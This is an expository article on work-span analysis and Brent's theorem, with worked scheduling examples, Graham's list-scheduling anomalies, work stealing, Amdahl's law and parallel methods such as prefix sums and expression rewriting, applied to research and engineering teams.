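# Work-span analysis and Brent's theorem applied to reasoning, research and engineering

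## Work, span and the dependency graph

Work-span analysis is a way to work out how long a job takes when several workers share it. It comes from parallel computing, where the workers are processors and the tasks are stretches of a program, but the same arithmetic applies to builders or mathematicians. The method requires knowing how long each task lasts and which other tasks must finish before it can start. These facts determine two limits on how much extra workers can speed up the job.

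A dependency graph is a set of tasks with an arrow from each task to every task that must wait for it. It has no loops, because a task on a loop would have to wait for itself and could never start. (Computer scientists call this a directed acyclic graph, or dag.) If a path of arrows leads from one task to another, the two are in series and must run one after the other. If no path leads either way, they are in parallel, which means they may overlap but don't have to. In the textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms*, Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein explain that the programmer states which tasks may run at the same time, and a scheduler decides during the run which of them actually do.

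Arrows in the dependency graph have various causes. In an example from *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959), builders must set up forms before they pour concrete. Adding staff doesn't change that order. Kelley and Walker also drew an arrow between two technically independent jobs when one would endanger the other's crew. That kind of arrow is no longer needed if someone finds a safer method.

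T_P is the time that P workers take to finish all the tasks. The work, T₁, is the sum of the task durations, which is the time one worker would need. The span, T∞, is the duration of the longest chain of dependent tasks, which is the least time possible with unlimited workers. A chain whose total duration equals the span is a critical path, and a graph can have more than one (Westrick, 2025, *Lecture 2 Notes*).

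Depth is the largest number of steps on any chain of dependent tasks. Many computer scientists use "depth" to mean span, which is harmless when every operation takes one unit of time, because the two are then equal. When tasks take different amounts of time, the two can differ, because span includes the duration of each step.

The average parallelism, T₁/T∞, is the work divided by the span. It is the largest speedup that any number of workers can give, where speedup is T₁/T_P, the time for one worker divided by the time for P workers. Kim's *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems* (2011) lists equivalent definitions from work by Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska. One of them, which explains the name, is the average number of processors that are busy when the supply of processors is unlimited.

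### An example with eight tasks

In a hypothetical project, each task takes one person between one and eight days, and any person can do any task.

| Task | Duration (days) | Waits for | Earliest start (day) | Earliest finish (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | nothing | 0 | 2 |
| B | 4 | A | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | A | 2 | 5 |
| D | 5 | A | 2 | 7 |
| G | 6 | A | 2 | 8 |
| E | 1 | B, C, D | 7 | 8 |
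| F | 8 | E | 8 | 16 |
| H | 3 | F, G | 16 | 19 |

The durations add up to 32 days of work. The last two columns come from a simple procedure for finding the longest path. Put the tasks in an order that respects the arrows, so that no task comes before something it waits for. Then go down the list once and give each task the latest finish among its prerequisites plus its own duration:

finish(task) = duration(task) + the largest finish(prerequisite)

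A task without prerequisites starts on day 0, and any other task starts when its last prerequisite ends. For example, E waits for B, C and D, which end on days 6, 5 and 7, so it starts on day 7 and ends on day 8. The span is the largest number in the final column, here 19 days. The first equation in Kelley and Walker's paper is the same rule, with the project's milestones numbered so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. The amount of computation grows only with the number of tasks plus the number of arrows, so a computer can handle large graphs easily.

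Tracing backwards from the last task, through the prerequisite that finished last at each step, gives the critical path. H could not start until F finished on day 16, although G had finished by day 8. F waited for E, E for D, and D for A. The critical path is therefore A-D-E-F-H, which takes 2 + 5 + 1 + 8 + 3 = 19 days, and the average parallelism is 32/19, or about 1.7.

The depth of this graph is five, because the longest chains have five tasks. There are three such chains, and only the one through D is critical. If G took 20 days instead of 6, the critical path would be A-G-H, which has three tasks and lasts 25 days, but the depth would still be five. The chain with the most tasks is therefore not always the critical path.

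Tasks off the critical path have slack, which is how long they can slip without delaying the whole project. G has eight days of slack, C has two, and B has one. Cutting D from five days to four reduces the span to 18 days. Because B has only one day of slack, A-B-E-F-H then becomes a critical path too, and cutting D further doesn't reduce the span.

### Two lower limits on the finishing time

The first limit is the work law, T_P ≥ T₁/P. P workers can do at most P days of work in one day, so they need at least T₁/P days to finish all the work. The second is the span law, T_P ≥ T∞. Workers must do the tasks in the longest chain one after another, however many workers there are, so P workers need at least T∞ days.

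The larger of the two limits applies. One person needs 32 days for the eight tasks. For two people, the work law gives a minimum of 16 days and the span law gives 19, so they need at least 19 days. The two limits are equal when the number of workers equals the average parallelism, which here is 32/19, or about 1.7. When this figure is so low, most of a large staff cannot help finish the project sooner.

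Three people can finish in 19 days. They start B, C and D together on day 2, and whoever finishes C on day 5 takes up G and completes it on day 11, well before it is needed for H. A fourth person would not shorten the project. Two people cannot finish in 19 days, although neither limit rules it out. B, C and D amount to twelve days of work, and the best split between two people takes seven days, so E starts on day 9 and the project ends on day 21. Both limits are lower bounds, and a real schedule may take longer than either. Brent's theorem gives an upper bound for schedules that never leave a worker idle while a task is ready.

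Most people would probably guess a parallelism higher than 1.7 from a drawing of the graph. The blog essay *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* (2022) includes a graph of 18 instructions whose parallelism readers can try to estimate by eye, perhaps as three or five. The longest chain has nine instructions, so if every instruction takes the same time, the parallelism is 18/9 = 2. A drawing spreads the parallel branches across the page, and people notice its width more readily than its length.

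The work of two parts of a job adds up whether they run in series or in parallel. Their spans add up only in series; in parallel, the span of the pair is the longer of the two. *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) illustrates this with a small program that calls one function five times. Three calls take 2k units each, the other two take k each, and the rest of the program takes one unit, so the work is 8k + 1. Three of the five calls are on parallel branches, where only the heaviest branch counts towards the span, so the span is 5k + 1. For large k, the average parallelism is about 1.6, close to that of the eight-task project.

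This analysis is idealised. *Parallel Algorithms* assumes processors of equal power and ignores scheduling overhead. The eight-task project likewise leaves out the time needed to explain task C to the colleague who takes over. Such overhead can only lengthen the real time, so both lower limits still hold.

In human projects, time spent waiting for a delivery belongs in the span but not in the work. Kelley and Walker treated such a wait as a job with its own duration and dependencies. It lengthens the chain it is on but occupies no worker, so counting it in the work would make the work law false.

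### Where the model came from

Project schedulers were computing longest paths by the late 1950s. In computing, the idea arose instead from the need to describe a parallel algorithm without tying it to a particular machine. Older descriptions were written for an idealised machine called the parallel random-access machine. They fixed the number of processors and specified what each one did at every moment. Vishkin (2010) names two drawbacks of this style in *Thinking in Parallel*: it does not show how the algorithm would run with more or fewer processors, and it requires detail that a compiler could fill in by itself.

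In 1982 Yossi Shiloach and Uzi Vishkin were working on a complicated parallel algorithm for finding the maximum flow through a network. They noticed that they could describe it at a high level using a scheduling principle that Richard Brent had proposed in 1974 for evaluating arithmetic expressions. The description lists all the operations that could happen at once in each step, however many there are, and leaves assigning them to processors for later. An algorithm described this way can be measured by its total number of operations and its number of steps. This approach is called the work-time, work-depth or work-span framework. Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska later proposed using the two quantities, under other names, as a general method of analysis.

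### How span differs from Amdahl's serial fraction

Outside theoretical computer science, people usually use Amdahl's law to find the limits of parallel work. In his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl defended the single fast processor against proposals to connect many. Data-management housekeeping made up about 40% of executed instructions, a share that had barely changed in ten years. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Because the housekeeping appeared to be sequential, it alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate.

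Amdahl's paper has no formula. The one that now carries the name splits a job into a fraction s that must run serially and a remainder that any number of workers can divide perfectly:

speedup with P workers = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

As the number of workers grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, where s is the fraction of the work that is sequential. In an example from the course page *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a tenth of the algorithm is sequential, so the speedup is at most ten.

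The serial fraction s has to be assumed in advance, as Amdahl did using statistics on a decade of other programs, whereas the span comes from the graph of the job at hand. In the eight-task project, with plenty of people available and every task started as early as possible, A, F and H each run alone, for 13 days in all. An observer might well take 13/32, about 41%, as the serial fraction. Amdahl's formula then allows a speedup of almost 2.5 with unlimited workers, for a finish after 13 days. The true limit is a speedup of 1.7, for a finish after 19 days, because the other tasks include a chain, D followed by E, that extra people cannot shorten. For two people the formula is too pessimistic, predicting 22.5 days when 21 are enough, because in that case G can run alongside F.

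Amdahl's law is a special case of work-span analysis. If a fraction s of the work has to run serially, the span is at least s times the work, and the average parallelism is at most 1/s. This bound is exact when the rest of the work can be divided without limit, but *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* argues that few applications divide cleanly into a serial part and a parallel part. The serial fraction also changes with the size of the job. In an example from *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, the parallel part of a program grows with the square of the input size and the serial part grows linearly, so larger problems have a smaller serial fraction.

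A serial fraction also doesn't show which tasks are worth shortening. The graph shows that cutting a day from D would help and cutting a day from G would not. But the fraction is easy to guess, and for many jobs nobody has drawn a graph.

The span depends on how the job is divided into tasks. If F turns out to consist of two independent halves of four days each, the work is still 32 days, but the span drops from 19 days to 15. A coarse list of tasks can hide this kind of parallelism, and it can also hide dependencies that are discovered only after the work has begun. When a program's parallel threads share memory, the order in which they run can also change the graph, so Moine and colleagues bound work and span over every graph the program could produce.

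Reasoning, research and engineering also consist of steps that depend on other steps. A mathematician cannot apply a lemma until somebody has proved it, and an experimenter who uses each result to choose the next experiment has to wait for that result. The same holds for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. According to *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), when agents pass results to one another along a dependency graph, the total delay depends on the critical path rather than on the number of agents. Adding workers to any of these activities helps only up to the average parallelism, which depends on how long the longest chains of steps are and how far a different way of working can shorten them, and both are seldom measured.

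## Brent's theorem and what a fixed number of workers can achieve

The work law and the span law rule out finishing times that are too short, but they don't guarantee that a team will come anywhere near them. Brent's theorem gives a guarantee. It applies to greedy schedules, which never leave a worker idle while a task is ready to start. A task is ready once everything it waits for has finished. With P workers, any greedy schedule finishes in time

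T_P ≤ (T₁ − T∞)/P + T∞

The right-hand side, Brent's bound, is the time a team would need if one person did the whole critical path while everybody else waited, and the team then shared the remaining work equally. A greedy schedule never takes longer than this, whichever ready tasks the workers choose.

### Proof

The schedule takes time T_P = F + I, where F is the total full time, when every worker is busy, and I is the total partial time, when at least one is idle.

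The total partial time I, when at least one worker is idle, cannot exceed the span T∞. At any such moment, the first task in the longest remaining chain cannot be waiting for an unfinished task, because adding that task would make the chain longer. An idle worker would have started the first task if it were ready, so it must already be under way. The same is true of any other chain tied for longest. Each day of partial time therefore shortens the remaining span by a day. Since the remaining span starts at T∞ and never grows, I ≤ T∞.

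The team does P days of work on each day of full time and at least one on each day of partial time. All of this adds up to T₁, so PF + I ≤ T₁, or F ≤ (T₁ − I)/P. Substituting this into T_P = F + I gives

T_P ≤ T₁/P + (1 − 1/P) × I

The right-hand side is largest when I equals T∞, and it then equals Brent's bound.

Pollett (2015), in *More Multithreaded algorithms*, gives a version of Brent's theorem for tasks made of unit-time steps. Adding the number of steps with all processors busy to the number with some idle gives a bound of T₁/P + T∞. This common form is slightly looser because it ignores the work done while some processors are idle.

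### How far a greedy schedule can be from the best

The best possible schedule takes at least T₁/P and at least T∞. Brent's bound is T₁/P + (1 − 1/P)T∞, so a greedy schedule takes at most 2 − 1/P times as long as the best one. That is 1.5 times for two workers and less than twice for any number, so choosing a better order of tasks can never save as much as half the time of a greedy schedule. Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides *Scheduling Anomalies* note that finding the best order is NP-hard in all but the simplest cases, which means nobody knows a general method that stays fast as the number of tasks grows.

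For two people on the eight-task project, Brent's bound is (32 − 19)/2 + 19 = 25.5 days. A greedy schedule can finish on day 21, 23 or 25, depending on the order in which they start B, C, D and G, which are all ready on day 2, when A has finished. If they start B and D, then C and finally G, they finish on day 21. If they start G and D, and then take B before C, E cannot begin until day 11 and the project ends on day 23. The worst choice is to start G and C, then B, and leave D until last, because D then finishes on day 13 and the project on day 25.

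| People | Larger lower limit (days) | Best schedule | Worst greedy schedule | Brent's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 19 | 21 | 25 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 22.25 |

With four people the order no longer matters, because nobody ever has to choose between ready tasks.

Brent's bound also gives a minimum speedup. If A is the average parallelism, P workers on a greedy schedule achieve a speedup of at least PA/(P + A − 1), a result Kim attributes to Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska. For a job with an average parallelism of 1,000, the speedup is at least 91 with 100 workers, about 500 with 1,000 and 909 with 10,000. The first 100 workers are nearly all useful, but the last 9,000 add less than the first 1,000 may already have delivered. Once a team is four times as large as the average parallelism, adding any number of workers can raise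 the speedup by at most 25%.

Pollett concludes that people designing programs for a machine with 10 or 100 processors have no reason to prefer a parallelism of 1,000,000 to one of 10,000. By the formula above, a parallelism of 10,000 already gives 100 processors a speedup of at least 99.

Eager and colleagues also showed that the fraction of the time the average worker is busy and the fraction of the maximum speedup the team achieves always add up to more than one. If the members of a greedy team are busy only 30% of the time, for example, the team already has more than 70% of the maximum speedup the graph allows. Hiring more workers would then add little, so a large improvement would require a shorter critical path.

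### What Brent and Graham proved

Calling the result Brent's theorem credits him with more than the papers support. In *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), Brent was studying how quickly several processors can evaluate a formula, and he needed a short lemma about scheduling. Suppose a computation takes t steps with unlimited processors and uses q operations, each lasting one unit of time. The lemma states that p processors can do it in time t + (q − t)/p. This is the bound above, with t as the span and q as the work.

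The proof goes through the computation one step at a time. If step i contains sᵢ operations, p processors need sᵢ/p units of time for it, rounded up to a whole number. The rounded value is at most (sᵢ + p − 1)/p, and adding this over all t steps gives the result. This proves only that one particular schedule is fast enough, the one in which all processors finish a step before any of them starts the next. That schedule may not be greedy, because when two processors have three operations to do in a step, one of them sits idle at the end even if an operation from the next step is ready.

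Eight years earlier, *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) had analysed a greedy method called list scheduling. Tasks may be of any length, and a processor that starts one carries on until it is done. All the tasks are in a fixed priority list. Whenever a processor becomes free, it takes the first ready task on the list. If no task is ready, it waits until another processor finishes one.

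Graham proved that every such schedule contains a chain of dependent tasks with a useful property: whenever any processor is idle, some other processor is working on a task from that chain. At most P − 1 processors can be idle at once, so the total idle time is at most (P − 1) × T∞. Adding the work and dividing by P gives

T_P ≤ (T₁ + (P − 1) × T∞)/P

which is Brent's bound written differently. Graham did not present it as a result about work and span, because the aim of the paper was to compare two schedules for the same tasks. The inequality is a step in that comparison.

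In *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing* (1999), Blumofe and Leiserson credit Brent and Graham with showing that some schedule takes at most T₁/P + T∞. They use the name "greedy-scheduling theorem" for the statement that every greedy schedule meets this bound. They describe it as a minimal extension and credit it to Eager and colleagues in 1989 and to an earlier paper of their own. Pollett uses the common name for the same statement, "Brent's Theorem (1974)", in lecture notes.

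Graham also asked whether a better priority rule would give a much better guarantee. The obvious candidate is to start the ready task that heads the longest chain of unstarted tasks. In the eight-task project, this rule picks D and B on day 2, then C, then G, which gives the best schedule for two people. In the worst case, though, its schedule takes nearly twice the best possible time when there are many processors. When no task depends on any other, the rule amounts to starting the longest task first, and the schedule takes at most a third longer than the best one. Graham left the proofs to a later paper, published in 1969. For ordinary cases, early computer simulations suggested that priority lists often gave schedules at least 10% longer than the best.

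### How an extra worker can lengthen the schedule

List scheduling sometimes behaves strangely. Harvey Mudd College reproduces an example from Graham with nine tasks, which take their priority from their number.

| Task | Duration (hours) | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | nothing |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 each | nothing |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 each | task 4 |
| 9 | 9 | task 1 |

Three workers start tasks 1, 2 and 3. Two of them finish at hour 2. One takes task 4, and the other waits because no task is ready. Task 1 finishes at hour 3, when task 9 is the only ready task, so a worker starts it and finishes at hour 12. The other two work through tasks 5 to 8 between hours 4 and 12. The job takes 12 hours, which is the best possible time because it equals the span.

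With a fourth worker, task 4 starts immediately and finishes at hour 2. Tasks 5, 6 and 7 are then ready, and three workers take them. At hour 3 the fourth worker finishes task 1 and could start task 9, but takes task 8 because it is higher on the list. Task 9 has to wait until hour 6, when the next worker is free. It ends at hour 15, so the extra worker has made the job three hours longer.

Other apparent improvements can also lengthen the schedule. If tasks 5 to 8 no longer have to wait for task 4, three workers need 16 hours instead of 12. If the dependencies stay and every task becomes an hour shorter, they need 13. In each case the long task starts later because short tasks with higher priority become ready first. Moving task 9 to the top of the list brings the four-worker schedule back to 12 hours. A larger team always has some schedule at least as good as the smaller team's, since the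 extra workers could do nothing.

These anomalies are consistent with Brent's theorem. The nine tasks contain 34 hours of work, so the theorem's upper bound is 19.3 hours for three workers and 17.5 for four. Adding a worker lowers the bound, but the actual time can rise as long as it stays below the new bound.

Graham worked out how much an anomaly can lengthen a job. If a team changes from P workers to P′, no task gets longer and no arrows are added, then the new list schedule takes at most 1 + (P − 1)/P′ times as long as the old one. Going from three workers to four can thus lengthen a job by at most half, and in the example it lengthens it by a quarter. Graham constructed examples that come arbitrarily close to the limit. The limit is small for a large expansion. Under the same assumptions, going from 10 workers to 1,000 can add at most 0.9% to the time.

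### Work stealing

Workers following a greedy schedule only have to know which tasks are ready now, so Brent's bound holds even when they discover later parts of the graph during the job. Choosing well among the ready tasks does require foresight, but even poor choices make the job take less than twice as long as the best ones.

Someone still has to keep track of which tasks are ready. Blumofe and Leiserson first describe a scheduler with one central pool of tasks, which meets the T₁/P + T∞ bound in theory. It doesn't scale, because all the processors compete for access to the pool. Their alternative, work stealing, has no central pool.

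The unit of scheduling is a thread, a sequence of instructions that can create further threads as it runs. Each processor keeps its own list of threads ready to run. When its current thread creates a new one, the processor puts the current thread at the bottom of the list and starts the new one. When its thread finishes or has to wait, the processor takes the next thread from the bottom. If the list is empty, the processor picks another processor at random and steals the thread at the top of that processor's list. If that list is empty too, it tries another processor.

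For a certain class of programs, the expected running time is T₁/P + O(T∞), where O(T∞) means at most some fixed multiple of the span. The proof adds up the time spent by all P processors. In each unit of time, a processor executes an instruction, tries to steal work from another processor, or waits because several processors are trying to steal from the same one. Executing instructions takes T₁ units in total. The expected number of steal attempts and the expected waiting time are each at most a constant times P × T∞. Dividing the sum by P gives the result.

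The number of steal attempts stays low because thieves take threads from the top of other processors' lists. A thread that is holding up the rest of the job is always at or just below the top of some processor's list, unless a processor is already running it. After a small multiple of P random attempts, a thief has very probably found that thread, and the longest chain advances.

The proof covers "fully strict" programs, in which a thread passes results only to the thread that created it. Many projects don't work this way. For example, a lemma may help someone working on a distant part of a proof. Blumofe and Leiserson report that a later paper extended the time bound to arbitrary computations.

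The fixed multiple seems to be close to one in practice. Blumofe and Leiserson built the method into Cilk, a C-based programming language, and found that the plain formula T₁/P + T∞ accurately predicts how long Cilk programs take. The multiple could in principle be large, which would weaken the guarantee for jobs with little parallelism.

The analysis also bounds how often tasks change hands. The bound on the expected number of steals depends on the number of processors and the span, but not on the amount of work. In a human team, each handover requires an explanation, which is a reason to let people continue with tasks that grow out of their own and look for other work only when they run out.

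### Estimating the span from timings

Often nobody knows the graph, but somebody has timed the job with one worker and with several. The two limits then give a range for the span. The span law puts it at T_P or less. Rearranging Brent's bound gives a minimum:

(P × T_P − T₁)/(P − 1) ≤ T∞ ≤ T_P

In the eight-task project, one person takes 32 days and two people take 21, so the span is between 10 and 21 days. Three people take 19 days, which narrows the range to between 12.5 and 19 days. If ten people also take 19 days, the span is at least 17.6 days. The width of the range is (T₁ − T_P)/(P − 1), so timings with large teams narrow it the most. Formal proofs suit this kind of experiment because a computer can check the same proof with one core and then with many.

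Fitting Amdahl's formula to the same two timings gives a serial part of (P × T_P − T₁)/(P − 1), which is the low end of the range. With the two-person timing, this gives 10 days, but the true span is 19 days.

Comparing several timings can also reveal a mistake. If a job takes 100 hours with one worker, 50 with four and 20 with ten, the four-worker time implies a span of at least 33 hours, but the ten-worker time implies a span of at most 20. Either the four workers left ready tasks untouched, the three jobs were not the same, or some other assumption failed.

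According to lecture notes from Indiana University, running a parallel program on one processor is an unfair baseline for measuring speedup, because the program contains synchronisation steps that a program written for one processor would leave out. To estimate the span, however, the single-worker time T₁ has to be the work in the graph that the team actually carried out. If T₁ comes from a lone worker using a more efficient method than the team's, it is too small and the calculated minimum for the span is too high.

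### When the limits fail

Real teams depart from the idealised model in several ways, which affect the lower limits and Brent's bound differently.

| Assumption | If it fails, can a team beat the lower limits? | If it fails, can a team exceed Brent's bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks, durations and arrows are fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Communication is free | No | Yes |
| Workers are interchangeable | Yes, if some are faster than the durations assume | Yes |
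| Workers recognise ready tasks at once | No | Yes |
| Tasks need nothing scarce except a worker | No | Yes |

The first assumption is the most doubtful one for research. Suppose a problem has two approaches, one that takes ten months and fails and another that takes one month and works. A researcher who tries the bad approach first needs eleven months. Two researchers who try both at once need only one month, after which they abandon the bad approach, so two people achieve a speedup of eleven. The work law still holds for the two months of work they did, but an estimate based on the lone researcher's eleven months would have ruled out this speedup. Discoveries can also add tasks, and then the job may take longer than a bound calculated from the original plan.

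The time a task takes can also change with the number of workers. Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics* gives an example from computing. Several processors together have more fast cache memory than one, so they fetch data from slow memory less often, and P processors can therefore be more than P times as fast as one.

Time spent communicating, which Brent explicitly ignored, slows the team down. When tasks depend closely on one another, it can exceed the time saved by sharing the work, making the team slower than one worker. To account for this, each handover can be added to the task graph as a task with its own duration. The theorem then applies to the enlarged graph, though the graph's work and span may grow with the team, because more people means more handovers.

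Workers with different speeds require a different model, such as the one *Bounds for LPT Schedules on Uniform Processors* (Gonzalez, Ibarra and Sahni, 1977) uses for independent tasks. A worker twice as fast as the plan assumes can complete the critical path in half the span, and a slow worker can delay it. Differences in skill can only lengthen the project. If only one person can do B, C and D in the eight-task project, those tasks must be done one after another, which takes twelve days, and the project takes 26 days. This is more than Brent's bound for two people and far more than the bound for a large staff.

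A single machine that B, C and D all need would cause the same delay. The dependency graph has no arrow for this conflict, since the three tasks can run in any order. In Garey and Graham (1975), *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, each task needs certain amounts of limited resources as well as a processor, and a ready task may have to wait for those resources. For AI researchers, the scarce resource could be computing power for experiments. A worker may then be idle while tasks are ready, so the proof's claim that the critical path advances whenever a worker is idle no longer holds.

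The same step fails when people are slow to recognize that a task is ready. If a manager needs a day to release each task after its prerequisites finish, the eight-task project takes at least 23 days, because the critical path has four arrows and each adds a day. Brent's bound for 13 people would be 20 days. These delays grow with the number of steps on a chain, so a chain of many short tasks can be delayed more than a chain of a few long ones with the same total duration.

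## Shortening the span by reorganising the computation

The span that limits a team depends on the method it uses. Another method may give the same result with a different dependency graph and a much shorter span, but it often requires more total work.

Adding n numbers is a simple example. Adding them one at a time to a running total that starts with the first number takes n − 1 additions. Each addition needs the result of the one before, so the span is n − 1 steps. Workers can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and continue until one total remains. Each step halves the number of values, so the span is log₂ n steps, rounded up. For 1,024 numbers, the span falls from 1,023 steps to 10, while the work stays at 1,023 additions.

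The tree works because addition is associative, which means (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Computers round their results, so the two methods can give slightly different totals, but the tree has the smaller worst-case rounding error.

If each addition combines two values, summing n numbers takes at least log₂ n parallel steps, because a value computed after t steps can depend on at most 2ᵗ of the original numbers, and the total depends on all of them.

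### Running totals

The balances on a bank statement are running totals. Each total is the previous one plus a new number, so computing n totals appears to need a chain of n − 1 steps. Sengupta, Lefohn and Owens, in *A Work-Efficient Step-Efficient Prefix-Sum Algorithm*, call this a good example of a computation that seems inherently sequential but has efficient parallel methods.

One such method uses doubling. In the first step, every position adds in the value one place to its left. In the next step it adds in the value two places to its left, then four, then eight. With eight numbers, three steps are enough:

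| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| After step 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

The three steps use 7, 6 and 4 additions, so the work is 17 additions instead of 7. A more economical method adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, finds the running totals of the pair sums by the same procedure, and then fills in the remaining positions with one addition each. For 1,024 numbers the methods compare as follows:

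| Method | Work (additions) | Span (steps) | Brent's bound with 10 processors (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Doubling | 9,217 | 10 | 931 |
| Pairing | 2,036 | 18 | 220 |

The fastest method depends on the number of processors. Doubling has the shortest span, but with ten processors pairing is over four times as fast as doubling. With two processors, doubling takes at least 4,609 steps, far more than one processor needs for the chain.

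The same methods work for any associative operation, and this makes them useful for problems that don't look like sums. Suppose that each year a savings account's balance x becomes ax + b, where a reflects the interest and b the deposit. The rule for two successive years is

a₂(a₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (a₁a₂)x + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as the rule for one year. Combining rules is associative, so workers can combine the rules for later years in a tree before anyone knows the balance in the earlier ones.

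### Rewriting arithmetic expressions

Brent needed the scheduling lemma for a larger result about arithmetic expressions. Take the lopsided expression

a + b(c + d(e + f(g + hi)))

Working outwards from the innermost bracket takes eight operations, each of which waits for the one before. To shorten this chain, let X stand for e + f(g + hi) and multiply out the brackets:

X = (e + fg) + (fh)i

a + b(c + dX) = (a + bc) + (bd)X

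Processors can now compute fg, fh, bc and bd in the first step and e + fg, (fh)i and a + bc in the second. They finish X in step 3, multiply it by bd in step 4 and add a + bc in step 5. This reduces the span from eight steps to five but increases the work from eight operations to ten.

Brent proved that this approach works for any expression built from addition, multiplication and division, however deeply its brackets are nested. Let n be the number of symbols, counting a variable again each time it appears. Every large expression contains a part X that has at least half of the symbols but whose own two sides have at most half each. If division is allowed, the whole expression equals (AX + B)/(CX + D), where A, B, C and D don't contain X. Processors work on the two sides of X and on the four coefficients at the same time, and joining the results adds four steps. Since each piece is about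 half the size of the original and can be split in the same way, the span is about 4 log₂ n. With p processors the time is at most

4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p

or 4 log₂ n + 2(n − 1)/p if the expression has no division.

An expression with about a million symbols (2²⁰) can thus be reorganised to have a span of at most 80 steps, even if its original span was over a million. The 10 in the formula accounts for the extra work this requires. Because of it, the formula guarantees a hundred processors a speedup of only about ten over one processor evaluating the original expression, and it guarantees no speedup with ten or fewer. Even so, Brent's method always comes within a factor of 14 of the best possible bound for expressions of a given size.

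Rounding errors can be serious when the expression contains division, and in 1974 Brent left open whether a numerically stable method could be as fast. Rewriting the expression also takes time. *Restructuring of Arithmetic Expressions for Parallel Evaluation* describes a related method that needs more than n log n operations for this step, so the method suits formulas that will be evaluated many times.

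An expression uses each intermediate result once, but most long computations reuse some of them. An algebraic circuit adds and multiplies, and can reuse results freely. In the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that such a circuit can be converted to one with depth at most a constant times (log n)² if its size and the degree of its polynomial grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Repeated squaring shows why the degree matters. It turns x into x^(2ᵗ) with t multiplications, and additions and multiplications cannot produce this result in fewer than t steps because each multiplication can at most double the degree.

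### Speculation

In some chains, each result determines which task comes next. Speculation shortens such a chain by doing the next task for every possible result before that result is known, then discarding the work that wasn't needed.

To add two 64-digit numbers by hand, people usually go from right to left, because each column may pass a carry to the next. Three people can do it in about half the time. One adds the right-hand halves, while the other two each add the left-hand halves, one assuming a carry and the other assuming none. The right-hand result then shows which left-hand answer to keep. The work is 96 column additions instead of 64.

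Longer chains of choices require much more work. Suppose a project has d + 1 stages, and each stage except the last has b possible results, each of which requires a different next stage. Running all the stages at once requires one version of the first stage, b versions of the second, and so on up to bᵈ versions of the last. The total number of tasks therefore grows roughly as bᵈ. A project with 11 stages becomes 2,047 tasks if each choice has two options, and more than 11 billion if each has ten.

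If each task needs one worker, a million workers can run 19 stages at once when each stage has two possible results, or six when each has ten. A billion workers can run 29 stages in the first case and nine in the second, so the speedup from full speculation grows only logarithmically with the number of workers. Choosing a batch of experiments before seeing any of their results is a milder form of speculation, because the batch need not cover every possibility.

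Speculation wastes less work when predictions are good. If people can predict each result correctly 90% of the time, 20 workers can each take one stage along the predicted path, and on average about 8.8 of those stages will be useful. Adding workers to the same path cannot raise this average above ten.

Speculation also adds little work when later stages depend on only a little information from earlier ones. In long addition, the earlier columns affect a column only through whether a carry arrives, however many columns came before. Workers can prepare both answers for every column and combine them in a tree, so the work grows by a modest factor instead of doubling with every column. The savings account is similar, because two numbers, a and b, describe how a year changes any opening balance. A stage that depends on the full history of d two-way choices has no such short description and may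 need 2ᵈ prepared answers.

*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Mak that exponentially many processors can always achieve a polynomial speedup, one that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input size n. In theory, then, extra processors can always shorten a long enough computation, but the number required soon becomes impractically large.

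### Problems that seem inherently serial

For some problems, nobody knows how to reduce the span greatly with a reasonable number of processors. Theorists usually define "greatly" and "reasonable" using a class of problems called NC. A problem is in NC if, for an input of size n, polynomially many processors (at most about nᵏ) can solve it in polylogarithmic time (at most about (log n)ᶜ steps), for some fixed k and c. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in at most about nᵏ steps, for some fixed k. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the processors in turn.

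A problem in P is P-complete if NC methods can translate every other problem in P into it. An NC method for any P-complete problem would therefore give an NC method for every problem in P.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to determine whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs true or false for given inputs. One processor can easily evaluate the gates in order. The problem is P-complete because a circuit can simulate any program, with a layer of gates for each step the program takes. A general method for shortening circuit evaluation would therefore shorten every program.

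Circuits reuse results, so Brent's rewriting doesn't solve this problem. If each gate in a chain of 50 uses the previous gate's result twice, writing the circuit as an expression copies every reused part and produces about 2⁵⁰ symbols. Brent's bound for the span of an expression that large is 200 steps, four times the length of the original chain.

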